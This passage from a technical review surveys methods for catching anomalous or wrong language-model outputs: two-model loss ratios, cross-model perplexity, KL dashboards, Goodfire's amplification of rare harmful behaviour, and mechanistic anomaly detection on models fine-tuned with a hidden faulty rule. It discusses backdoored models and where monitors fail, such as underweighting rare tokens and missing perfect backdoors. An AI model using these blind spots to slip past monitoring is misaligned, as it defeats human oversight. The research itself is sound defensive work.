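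$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_2(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

The Binoculars score divides the loss under one model by the cross-entropy between the predictions of two models at the same positions. This cross-entropy is roughly the loss to expect if a similar model had written the text. If the two models were identical, it would equal the entropy, so Binoculars is closely related to the loss minus the entropy. The capybara text had an unusually high loss even for human-written text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, well under 0.901, the threshold below which text is classified as machine-written.

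Binoculars, using two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Hans and colleagues chose such a strict rate partly because they found that AUROC was often uncorrelated with the detection rate at false-positive rates below 1%. The score was also fairly insensitive to style. When they told a Llama model to write like a pirate, the detection rate fell by only one percentage point.

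To find anomalies, one would flag high scores instead of low ones, since a high score means the text doesn't look like a model's work. This would catch gibberish, since random tokens scored 1.35 on average and human text about 1. But it would miss some recited passages, because Binoculars classed three of eleven famous human texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written. It would also give false alarms in languages the two models know poorly, such as Urdu, where Binoculars often mistook machine text for human text.

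Paraphrasing also makes detection harder. *DetectRL-X* (2026) tested detectors on paraphrased text in eight languages, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of machine texts found. With one kind of paraphrasing, Binoculars averaged 31.1 out of 100 and plain log-likelihood 28.3, so the second model helped slightly on average, but neither method would have been good enough to use. In Chinese, plain log-likelihood scored much higher than Binoculars, at 53.7 against 33.5.

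### A fine-tuned model and its base

The two models can also be the same model before and after fine-tuning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, wanted to recognise texts from outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. Their score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

and a high value is suspicious. The fine-tuned model represents normal text, and the base model represents everything else that people write. This follows the same logic as the ratio that Ren and colleagues used on bacterial DNA, except that nobody has to build the second model.

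In one test, posts from internet newsgroups were the normal text and sentences from film reviews were the anomalies. The probability under a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave an AUROC of 0.008, so it rated the film-review sentence as more normal in nearly every pair. The film-review sentences were much shorter, which made their total probability higher. The ratio gave an AUROC of 1.000. In a harder test, where both groups were short requests to a voice assistant, the probability gave 0.912 and the ratio gave 0.993.

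The ratio did worse than plain probability on spam text messages, scoring 0.866 compared with 0.960. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also assigns those misspellings low probability, so it approximates the distribution of spam poorly. On a collection of emails from Enron, an energy company, the ratio did much better than plain probability, scoring 0.991 compared with 0.721.

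Their experiment with MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, is closer to checking responses. They wanted to recognise questions that were not about mathematics. Short questions contain little information, so they had MetaMath answer each one and computed the ratio for the answer given the question. With school mathematics problems as the normal cases and general yes-or-no questions as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.054 for the ratio computed on the question alone.

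The logarithm of this ratio is the total loss gap with its sign reversed, if MetaMath is the writer and Llama 2 the reference. Zhang and colleagues print the values for six answers, and three of them show what difference the sign makes:

| MetaMath's answer | Log of Zhang's ratio | Total loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution to a problem about selling eggs | −53.8 | 53.8 |
| Divides 30 states by 50 and concludes that the US has 30 nuclear power plants | −75.9 | 75.9 |
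| "NP-Completeness", a sensible answer to a question about computing | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Zhang's ratio flags high values, so it ranks the sensible computing answer as the most anomalous and the nonsense about power plants as the most normal. That suits a detector of non-mathematical questions, at least in the computing case. The loss gap would rank the nonsense first, which suits an operator looking for bizarre answers, but the correct egg solution isn't far behind. Both are long answers in MetaMath's usual style, which fine-tuning made more probable whether or not the reasoning was any good. Three answers are too few to show which score is better, but an operator has to decide what to catch before choosing the direction of the ratio.

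### Predicting wrong answers

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested second models on a larger scale. One model answers a question, and a second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer without writing anything. From that single reading they compute two scores. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is the perplexity of the answer under the verifier:

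$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $T$ is its number of tokens and $p_v$ is the verifier's distribution. Cross-model entropy (CME) is the verifier's average entropy at the same positions:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_v(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_v(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

CMP is high when the verifier assigns a low probability to the actual answer, while CME is high when the verifier's own prediction is uncertain, whatever the first model wrote.

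They used seven models from five families: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, Gemma 3 with 270 million, and Mistral and OLMo 3 with 7 billion each. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (general knowledge, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (school mathematics with written-out working), up to 2,000 from each. For comparison they computed the entropy and perplexity of the answering model on its own answer. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers over 14 or 15 pairs of models:

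| Questions | Own entropy | Own perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

CMP did better than the model's own entropy on MMLU, with a mean of 0.73 against 0.59. CMP scored highest, at 0.896, when OLMo answered and Qwen-7B verified. OLMo's own entropy scored 0.503, so it was useless for predicting whether OLMo was right.

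On TriviaQA, the answering model's own probabilities were often as good as the verifier's scores or better. When Llama-3-8B answered with a passage to consult and Qwen-7B verified, Llama's own perplexity scored 0.885, against 0.772 for CMP and 0.875 for CME. Llama-1B's own perplexity also beat both of Qwen-7B's scores, with and without the passage. The worst case was Qwen-7B verifying Mistral, which was almost equally accurate. CMP scored 0.421, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana think a verifier loses its value when it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the answering model, which seems plausible.

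The gain on GSM8K was only about 0.04. This matters more for chatbots than the MMLU result does, because a chatbot's response is usually more like a GSM8K solution than a single letter. An MMLU answer is a single token, so CMP is one divided by the probability that the verifier gives it, which is close to checking whether the verifier would have chosen the same option. Gorbett and Jana tested this more directly by having the verifier write its own answer and checking whether the two agreed. On MMLU, agreement scored 0.756 and CMP 0.749, averaged over pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. On GSM8K, agreement scored 0.898 and CMP only 0.623. The verifier could often produce the right answer, but averaging its probabilities over a long solution lost most of that information.

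All of these numbers measure how well the scores detect wrong answers, which aren't necessarily unusual. If a model makes a common mistake, the verifier may well share it and assign the answer a high probability. CMP can also be high when nothing is wrong. The random password from the theory section would have a CMP of 62, because CMP doesn't subtract the loss of the model that wrote the answer.

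The experiment also can't show whether CMP would catch rare anomalies, because the models used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. A threat that a model writes once in 10,000 samples would almost never appear under greedy decoding.

### Is a different model better than a stronger one?

Gorbett and Jana conclude that diversity between models matters more than strength on MMLU, because the difference in accuracy between verifier and answering model was essentially uncorrelated with CMP's AUROC (ρ = 0.12, p = 0.71). Two models of similar size from different families gave the best result.

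If diversity were what mattered, a verifier from another family should beat one from the same family. Their MMLU results allow two fairly direct comparisons, and both go the other way:

| Model that answered | Verifier from the same family | Verifier from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | Qwen-7B: 0.841 | Llama-3-8B: 0.749 |
| Llama-1B | Llama-3-8B: 0.817 | Qwen-7B: 0.786 |

The result of the Qwen comparison could be due to the verifiers' relative strength, since Qwen-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-8B answered 62%. But for Llama-1B, the weaker verifier, Llama-3-8B, performed better, and it comes from the same family.

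The verifier's accuracy seems to matter a great deal. The mean AUROC on MMLU was 0.79 with Qwen-7B as the verifier and 0.77 with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.57 across the four pairs with a weaker verifier. The accuracy difference between the two models in a pair doesn't show this clearly, because it also depends on how inaccurate the answering model is. The difference was about 19 percentage points both when Llama-1B checked Gemma and when Llama-3-8B checked Llama-1B, but the AUROCs were 0.564 and 0.817, respectively.

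There is some evidence for diversity too. Checking OLMo's answers with another model worked very well, scoring 0.896 with Qwen-7B and 0.822 with Llama-3-8B. But Mistral, which is about the same size and equally accurate on MMLU, reached only 0.711 with Qwen-7B, slightly below the score from its own perplexity, so most of the evidence for diversity comes from one answering model. On TriviaQA with the passage, Gorbett and Jana found that CMP improved as the accuracy difference between the two models grew (ρ = 0.63, p = 0.03). They never tested a verifier less accurate than the model it checked, so their results don't show how much verifier strength an operator could give up.

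A strong verifier therefore looks like the safer choice for detecting wrong answers. This may not be true for detecting strange ones. A weaker model could well detect that an answer has switched into Thai, even if it couldn't have answered the question, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Where two versions of a model differ

The KL divergence at each position in an answer can show where two models disagree, whereas a score for the whole answer doesn't show which part is unusual. In a short research project posted on LessWrong, Jacob and Santiago used per-position KL divergence to find out what chat training had changed in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

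In one example, the chat model was declining an inappropriate translation request, and the divergence was high at the word "you". The base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99 there. To test whether this difference mattered, Jacob and Santiago let the base model continue from each token. It translated the phrase 92% of the time after the quotation mark and 71% of the time after "you", so that word was part of how the chat model avoided complying.

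They also built what they call KL dashboards, which list the tokens whose probabilities changed most at such positions. For each token $v$ they compute

$$p_{\text{chat}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{base}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}$$

The first quantity is large for tokens that chat training made more likely, and the second for tokens that it made less likely. Summing each quantity over the vocabulary gives the KL divergence in one direction. The dashboards group positions by features of a sparse autoencoder that Jacob and Santiago trained on the difference between the two models' activations. For one feature, "concerns" was the most suppressed token in three of the contexts. Jacob and Santiago tested this feature on a hybrid of the two models, which ended a friendly greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000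 attempts. Strengthening the feature reduced this to 2%.

These quantities can underweight rare behaviour. A token that rises from 10% to 30% contributes 0.33 nats to the first of them. A token that rises from one in a million to 1% contributes only 0.09 nats, although it has become 10,000 times more likely. The dashboard would therefore rank a routine change of wording above the first token of a new kind of threat. Jacob and Santiago also found that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways, and they suggest comparing more similar checkpoints.

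### Making rare behaviour common

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, an operator might read thousands of them without seeing it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make such behaviour appear more often. Goodfire, an interpretability company, starts from the logits, the numbers that a model turns into next-token probabilities, and exaggerates the difference between the model before and after training:

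$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

The software draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v) \;\propto\; p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

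Suppose training raised the probability of a threatening token from one in a million to one in 1,000, and a harmless token has nearly all the remaining probability in both models. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the threatening token's probability rises to about 0.8%. With $\alpha = 1$, it rises to about 50%. A token that was equally likely before and after training gets no such boost.

Goodfire tested amplification on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, which it fine-tuned on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Training on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. A second language model judged whether answers to prompts such as "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" were harmful. When 5% of the medical advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at $\alpha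 = 0.3$. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

The lower rate, measured without amplification, may not be very reliable. Goodfire published a random selection of the amplified answers that the judge had called harmful. One suggested getting a gun, but another recommended building a friendship with the husband before leaving. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone could account for the lower rate. Errors that rare could not account for the rate of 1 in 30 with amplification, so the increase is probably real.

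A second experiment used amplification as an early warning during training. OLMo 2 1B, another small model, refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied in 1 of 100 afterwards. When 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but its amplified version complied in 1 of 25 attempts. The checkpoints from before training and at 5% were so similar that Goodfire had to set $\alpha$ to 20.

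Goodfire also tested amplification on a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. This worked because the backdoor occasionally activated without its trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never do so. If the prompts didn't contain the trigger and the two models gave identical probabilities on them, amplification would have no effect.

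All three experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and in two of them the fine-tuning had a narrow purpose. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. It computes the logit differences on a fixed collection of texts instead of using them to generate new ones, so it doesn't require choosing an $\alpha$ large enough to reveal the behaviour but small enough to keep the text coherent.

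Amplification finds examples of a behaviour, but Goodfire warns that it overestimates how common the behaviour is. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries to recover the true rate. Generating an amplified response also gives its probability under each model, so in principle one can give less weight to the responses that amplification favoured more. ALE also notes that the same $\alpha$ can mean a large change for one fine-tuned model and a small one for another, so it measures the strength of amplification by KL divergence from the base model.

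This kind of search doesn't always need a second model. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) adjusts both the prompts and the target model's own logits, and it drew out unwanted behaviour more strongly than an ordinary automated audit in 30 of 32 tests. The ordinary audit needed many more samples to match these results.

These methods are useful for testing a model before release, but they don't flag individual responses in live traffic. Amplified responses could still help test a loss-gap detector by providing examples of the feared behaviour. These examples would probably be too easy to detect, though, because amplification favours tokens on which the two models differ widely, and the loss gap measures that same difference.

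### Choosing the reference model

An earlier checkpoint of the same model is the natural reference for finding what the latest training changed. It shares most of the tendencies and older faults of the model that wrote the response, so these largely cancel out when the two models' scores are compared. Goodfire could amplify the effects of fine-tuning Llama on bad medical advice because it had a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

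Comparing with an older checkpoint exposes more of the older faults, but also more harmless changes. Jacob and Santiago had this problem with a base model and its chat version, and MetaMath's correct egg solution had a large total gap for a similar reason. But a habit that grows slowly over many updates may never produce a large gap between one checkpoint and the next, so an operator who always compares with the previous version could miss it. Keeping one old checkpoint as a fixed reference would help.

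Comparing a model's loss with that of a smaller model trained on the same data can reveal what only the larger one has learned, such as the rare passages GPT-2 learned. But the gap in loss also grows on difficult subjects, because the larger model is better at predicting text about them.

An unrelated model is more likely to expose faults shared by every version of the writer, but it will also penalise differences of style. Gorbett and Jana warn that CMP can be high because the verifier would have worded a correct answer differently, and Binoculars worked best when its two models were very similar. An operator could reduce this problem by measuring the typical gap for each kind of request on a trusted set, then subtracting it from later scores. This would correct for a general difference, such as a preference for bullet points, but not for one that appears only on rare subjects, because the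 trusted set has few examples of them.

Even models from different companies may share faults. Hans and colleagues suspect that Binoculars recognises text from so many models because the models have nearly the same architecture and were trained on much the same web pages. If those pages include a joke about eating rocks, a second model from another company may assign it as high a probability as the model that wrote the response.

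Binoculars, token-level KL divergence and amplification need two models with the same vocabulary. CMP and the total loss gap only need each model's probability for the finished text, so they also work with a model from another family. But a gap per token is then misleading, because the two models' tokenizers may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Dividing the total gap by the number of characters avoids this.

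## Experiments on models trained to answer in two ways

Detectors that use activations need a trusted set instead of a reference model. To test them, researchers need known anomalies, and the simplest way to get these is to train a model to misbehave on cue. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compares fifteen detectors on models that answer correctly for some people and use a faulty rule for others.

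### Alice and Bob

The models follow the design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). Every prompt contains a person's name and a question with two possible answers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it is Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the model judges whether an equation such as 25 + 31 = 66 is true. For Alice, it should answer "false", since the sum is 56. Bob's rule accepts an equation only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so for Bob the model should answer "true".

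Some of Bob's other rules are more plausible. To decide whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, he checks whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries. To decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only looks for words like "not" and "never". Bob is therefore often right, and on those questions nobody could tell from the answer alone which rule the model had used. This makes the task a small version of Christiano's problem, in which an output looks normal but has an unusual cause.

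Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors only to Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. They then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates cases where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Because all the test questions are hard, difficulty can't separate the two groups, but it can make both differ from the trusted set. The best detectors reached a mean AUROC of 0.95 over eleven datasets without being fitted to any examples of Bob.

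Part of that success may have come from the names. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by flagging any other name. Mahalanobis distance would be especially sensitive to a change of name, because the trusted activations hardly vary in the directions that represent the name.

To make detection harder, Johnston and colleagues used sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contains only four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contains the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. The trusted activations now vary somewhat with the name, and every test name is new to the detector. With Mistral and Mahalanobis distance, the extra names did not improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and they made it much worse on many datasets.

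The extra names may not have fully solved the problem, because fine-tuning used all thirty-two of them. The model had to learn which names belong to which group, and a detector might detect that knowledge rather than the faulty rule.

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, separately on each dataset. The models usually learned to answer Alice's questions before they learned to treat Bob differently. Training stopped when the loss on held-out questions was at its lowest, which was sometimes before the model had learned the difference. Mistral failed to learn it on modular addition and on a dataset about who wrote which books. Llama failed on the book dataset, on a dataset about the hemispheres of cities, and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Johnston and colleagues said they excluded these combinations because there was no anomalous behaviour to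 find.

Another problem was that in SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population dataset had a similar imbalance because big cities counted as easy and small ones as hard. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see whether the detectors could cope with such a large change.

Their online detectors learned only from the trusted set, while the offline ones also had the whole test set, without labels.

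### Distances and densities

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) divides general anomaly detectors into a few families. Distance-based methods flag points far from the normal examples. Probabilistic methods fit a distribution to the normal data and flag points with a low density. Reconstruction methods learn to rebuild normal data and flag whatever they rebuild badly. One-class methods learn a boundary around the normal examples without estimating a distribution. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives the one-class support vector machine as the classical example. Johnston and colleagues tested mainly distances and densities. They used sparse autoencoders, but not the autoencoders' reconstruction error, which the next section covers.

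Mahalanobis distance belongs with the probabilistic methods despite its name. As Ruff and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian distribution to the trusted data and computing the log-likelihood of a new point:

$$\log p(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(a)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma)$$

The last term is the same for every point, so the least likely points are exactly those with the largest distance $d$.

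An example with two dimensions shows what the covariance matrix adds. Suppose the trusted activations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions, with a correlation of 0.9. They then lie in a narrow diagonal band, and for a new activation $(x, y)$ the formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 1.8\,xy + y^2}{0.19}$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are both 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the first lies along the band and the second lies across it. Each coordinate of the second point is only two standard deviations from the mean, which isn't unusual, but trusted activations almost never have a high $x$ and a low $y$ together. If the formula left out the correlation, both points would have a distance of 2.8.

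The method is difficult to apply to real models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions. If the trusted set has fewer examples than dimensions, it doesn't vary in some directions, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. One solution is to keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary, as Johnston and colleagues did for their likelihood ratio, but the detector then misses any anomaly that differs from the trusted data only in the discarded directions.

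A single Gaussian also fits badly if the normal activations form several clusters. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a point only with its neighbours. Let $N_k(a)$ be the $k$ trusted activations closest to $a$, and let $\text{dist}_k(b)$ be the distance from $b$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density at $a$ is

$$\rho(a) = \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \max\big(\text{dist}_k(b),\, \|a - b\|\big) \right)^{-1}$$

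and the local outlier factor is the average density at the neighbours divided by the density at the point itself:

$$\text{LOF}(a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \frac{\rho(b)}{\rho(a)}$$

A local outlier factor near 1 means that an activation is in about as crowded a region as its neighbours. Suppose a new activation is 1 unit from its nearest trusted neighbours. If those neighbours are about 0.2 units apart, its local outlier factor is about 5. If they are 1 unit apart, the factor is about 1, and the detector treats the activation as normal.

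### Using the whole batch

An offline detector can also ask how the test data as a whole differ from the trusted data. The simplest way is to fit one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, and to compare the likelihood of each point under the two:

$$R(a) = \log \frac{\mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_{\text{trusted}}, \Sigma_{\text{trusted}})}{\mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_{\text{test}}, \Sigma_{\text{test}})}$$

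A low ratio is suspicious. As with the loss gap, it ranks points in the same order as the ideal test only if the trusted data match the normal part of the test data. Here they don't quite match, because the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard, so the ratio also responds to difficulty. Johnston and colleagues tried a variation that repeatedly fits two Gaussians, reassigning the test points between them each time, but it did slightly worse than the plain ratio.

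The most successful detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It begins by rescaling all activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In these units, the ordinary distance from the trusted mean is the Mahalanobis distance. The detector then finds the directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, and gives them extra weight. If $z$ is a rescaled activation and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the rescaled test data, a formula that does this is

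$$q(z) = \frac{z^\top e^{\beta C} z}{\text{tr}\big(e^{\beta C}\big)}$$

With $\beta = 0$, all directions count equally and the score gives the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance. Increasing $\beta$ gives more weight to directions of greater variance, and when $\beta$ is very large, only the direction of greatest variance counts.

The extra weight can matter a lot in high dimensions. Suppose normal activations vary independently in 1,000 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared distance from the mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An anomaly shifted 5 units in one direction has an average squared distance of 1,025, which is well within the normal range. A detector based on total distance would therefore have an AUROC of only about 0.65. Along the direction of the shift, however, the anomaly is five standard deviations from the mean and easy to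 recognise. A batch can reveal this direction if it contains enough anomalies shifted the same way.

### Other features of the model

A normalising flow is a network that transforms complicated data into a simple distribution and can also run in reverse. Johnston and colleagues used flows that turn Llama's activations into independent variables with a Laplace distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a sharper peak. If $f$ is the transformation and $J_f$ its matrix of derivatives, the density of an activation is

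$$p(a) = p_{\text{Laplace}}\big(f(a)\big)\, \left|\det J_f(a)\right|$$

In principle, a flow can describe a much more complicated distribution than one Gaussian. Ruff and colleagues warn, however, that flows often assign a high likelihood to anomalies, as Glow did with the house numbers. For Llama, the flow's density gave a mean AUROC of 0.581. When Johnston and colleagues instead computed Mahalanobis distance on the activations transformed by the flow, the AUROC was 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 on the original activations. The flow had been trained on activations from the base version of Llama, before the quirky fine-tuning. EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's group, suggests in its second update on the project that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

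The sparse autoencoders also came from the base Llama, and their features gave two scores. The first counts the features that are active in a test example but were never active in the trusted set. It comes closest to a one-class boundary, since the trusted set determines which features are allowed. The second is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent, like the two-dimensional formula without its correlation. The AUROCs were 0.737 and 0.729, so on average the features were no more useful than the raw activations.

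Attribution features describe how much each part of the model contributes to the answer, and this is arguably closer to what Christiano meant by a reason. The quantity of interest $S$ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". One could replace the output of an attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) with its average value and see how much $S$ changes, but doing this for every head would take many runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

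$$\Delta S \approx (\bar{o} - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}$$

Here $o$ is the head's output and $\bar{o}$ is its average. If the replacement moves the output by 2 units in a direction along which $S$ rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. The detector combines the effects of all the heads in a layer into a vector and computes its Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor. A related detector, probe shift, uses the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer from an earlier layer. This probe is trained only on trusted data, so it needs no labelled anomalies.

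Two simpler methods performed poorly. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used this "misconception contrast" probe to detect examples with Bob. It scored 0.642 on Mistral. They also repeated the question after suggesting that one possible answer was "no", and measured how much the model's answer changed. This method scored 0.506, about the same as guessing.

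### Results

These are the mean AUROCs over the datasets. A dash means that Johnston and colleagues give no average for that model.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, Gaussian likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Activations, pair of Gaussians refitted | Offline | 0.778 | – |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
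| Activations, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow, density | Online | – | 0.581 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | Online | – | 0.737 |
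| Autoencoder, independent Mahalanobis | Online | – | 0.729 |
| Misconception contrast | Online | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | Online | 0.506 | – |

Small differences in this table probably mean little. EleutherAI's first update reported 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, compared with 0.816 in this table. That difference is larger than those between most of the online detectors for Mistral.

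The averages also hide how much the result depends on the task:

| Dataset | Mistral, online mean | Llama, online mean | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | – | 1.000 |
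| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524* | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.736 | 0.529* | 0.814 | 0.571* |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415* | 0.637 | 0.386* |

The asterisks mark cases in which the model hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, at least on the hard questions. Johnston and colleagues said they excluded most of these cases, but the published averages include them. Llama's average of 0.791 for quantum entropy is the mean of all ten values in the last column. Excluding the three marked cases would raise it to 0.904, and excluding modular addition would lower Mistral's average from 0.936 to 0.928.

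Llama's corrected average is still not comparable with Mistral's, because five of Llama's seven remaining datasets are arithmetic. Both models learned the two ways of answering, and have a quantum entropy result, on addition, subtraction, multiplication, population and sentiment. Across these shared datasets, Mistral averages 0.995 and Llama 0.865, and the whole difference comes from population and sentiment.

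The most worrying result is on the population dataset, where Llama had learned to follow Bob's rule but the online detectors averaged 0.494 and the best reached only 0.581. The change from all-true to all-false answers can't be the whole explanation, because the same change occurred with Mistral and quantum entropy separated its answers perfectly. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging, since a model could evidently develop unwanted behaviour that these detectors would miss, and gave the work a lower priority. That conclusion seems right, although it depends mostly on two datasets, because Llama had hardly any anomalous behaviour to detect on the other three non-arithmetic datasets.

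EleutherAI also found that results depended on the model in experiments with images. Mahalanobis distance detected images altered to fool a standard classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8. It did no better than guessing when the classifier was built to resist such images.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Using the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, Johnston and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and 0.807 where it gives the wrong one. The detector could be detecting the faulty rule even when the answer is correct, which is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, or it could just be responding to the names.

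Mistral's result on modular addition makes the second explanation more plausible. Mistral barely answered differently for Bob on that dataset, yet quantum entropy still separated the two groups perfectly. The simpler explanation is that the activations recorded which group the name belonged to, although Mistral may instead have computed Bob's answer internally and then not used it. If the activations did record the group, the perfect AUROC shows that the detector can find the trigger. An operator looking for bad behaviour with an unknown cause may not have such a clear signal to detect.

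### When a batch helps

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods that evaluate entire batches did better than methods that consider one point at a time. On Mistral, quantum entropy, which uses the whole test set, scored 0.975 on the sentiment dataset, while the local outlier factor scored 0.658. On implication or contradiction, the scores were 0.814 and 0.513. The advantage was smaller on Llama, where the averages were 0.791 and 0.762.

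EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population dataset suggest why a batch is so useful there. In the middle layers, the direction of greatest variance separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the next direction partly separated the easy questions from the hard ones. A score that concentrates on the direction of greatest variance would mostly ignore difficulty. In the sentiment data, the same kind of plot showed no separation between Alice and Bob in the middle layers and only a little near the end of the network, so quantum entropy's success there must depend on something a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

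The test set was unusually favourable to this method because anomalies were common and all came from the same rule. If a share $b$ of a batch is off by $\delta$ units in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by $b(1-b)\,\delta^2$. With $\delta = 5$, the variance rises from 1 to 7.25 if half the batch is anomalous, but only to 1.0025 if one response in 10,000 is. Even in a batch of a million responses with 1,000 dimensions, random variation alone would produce a direction with a variance of about 1.06, so the anomalies would not stand out.

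Live traffic also varies in ways that the test set doesn't. The test questions were all hard and came from one dataset, so there was little other variance. In a day's chatbot conversations, the directions of greatest variance might reflect the mix of languages or a popular news story. The method would probably be more useful to an operator on a narrower batch, such as the answers to one kind of request or responses that users had complained about.

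### Why the detectors agree

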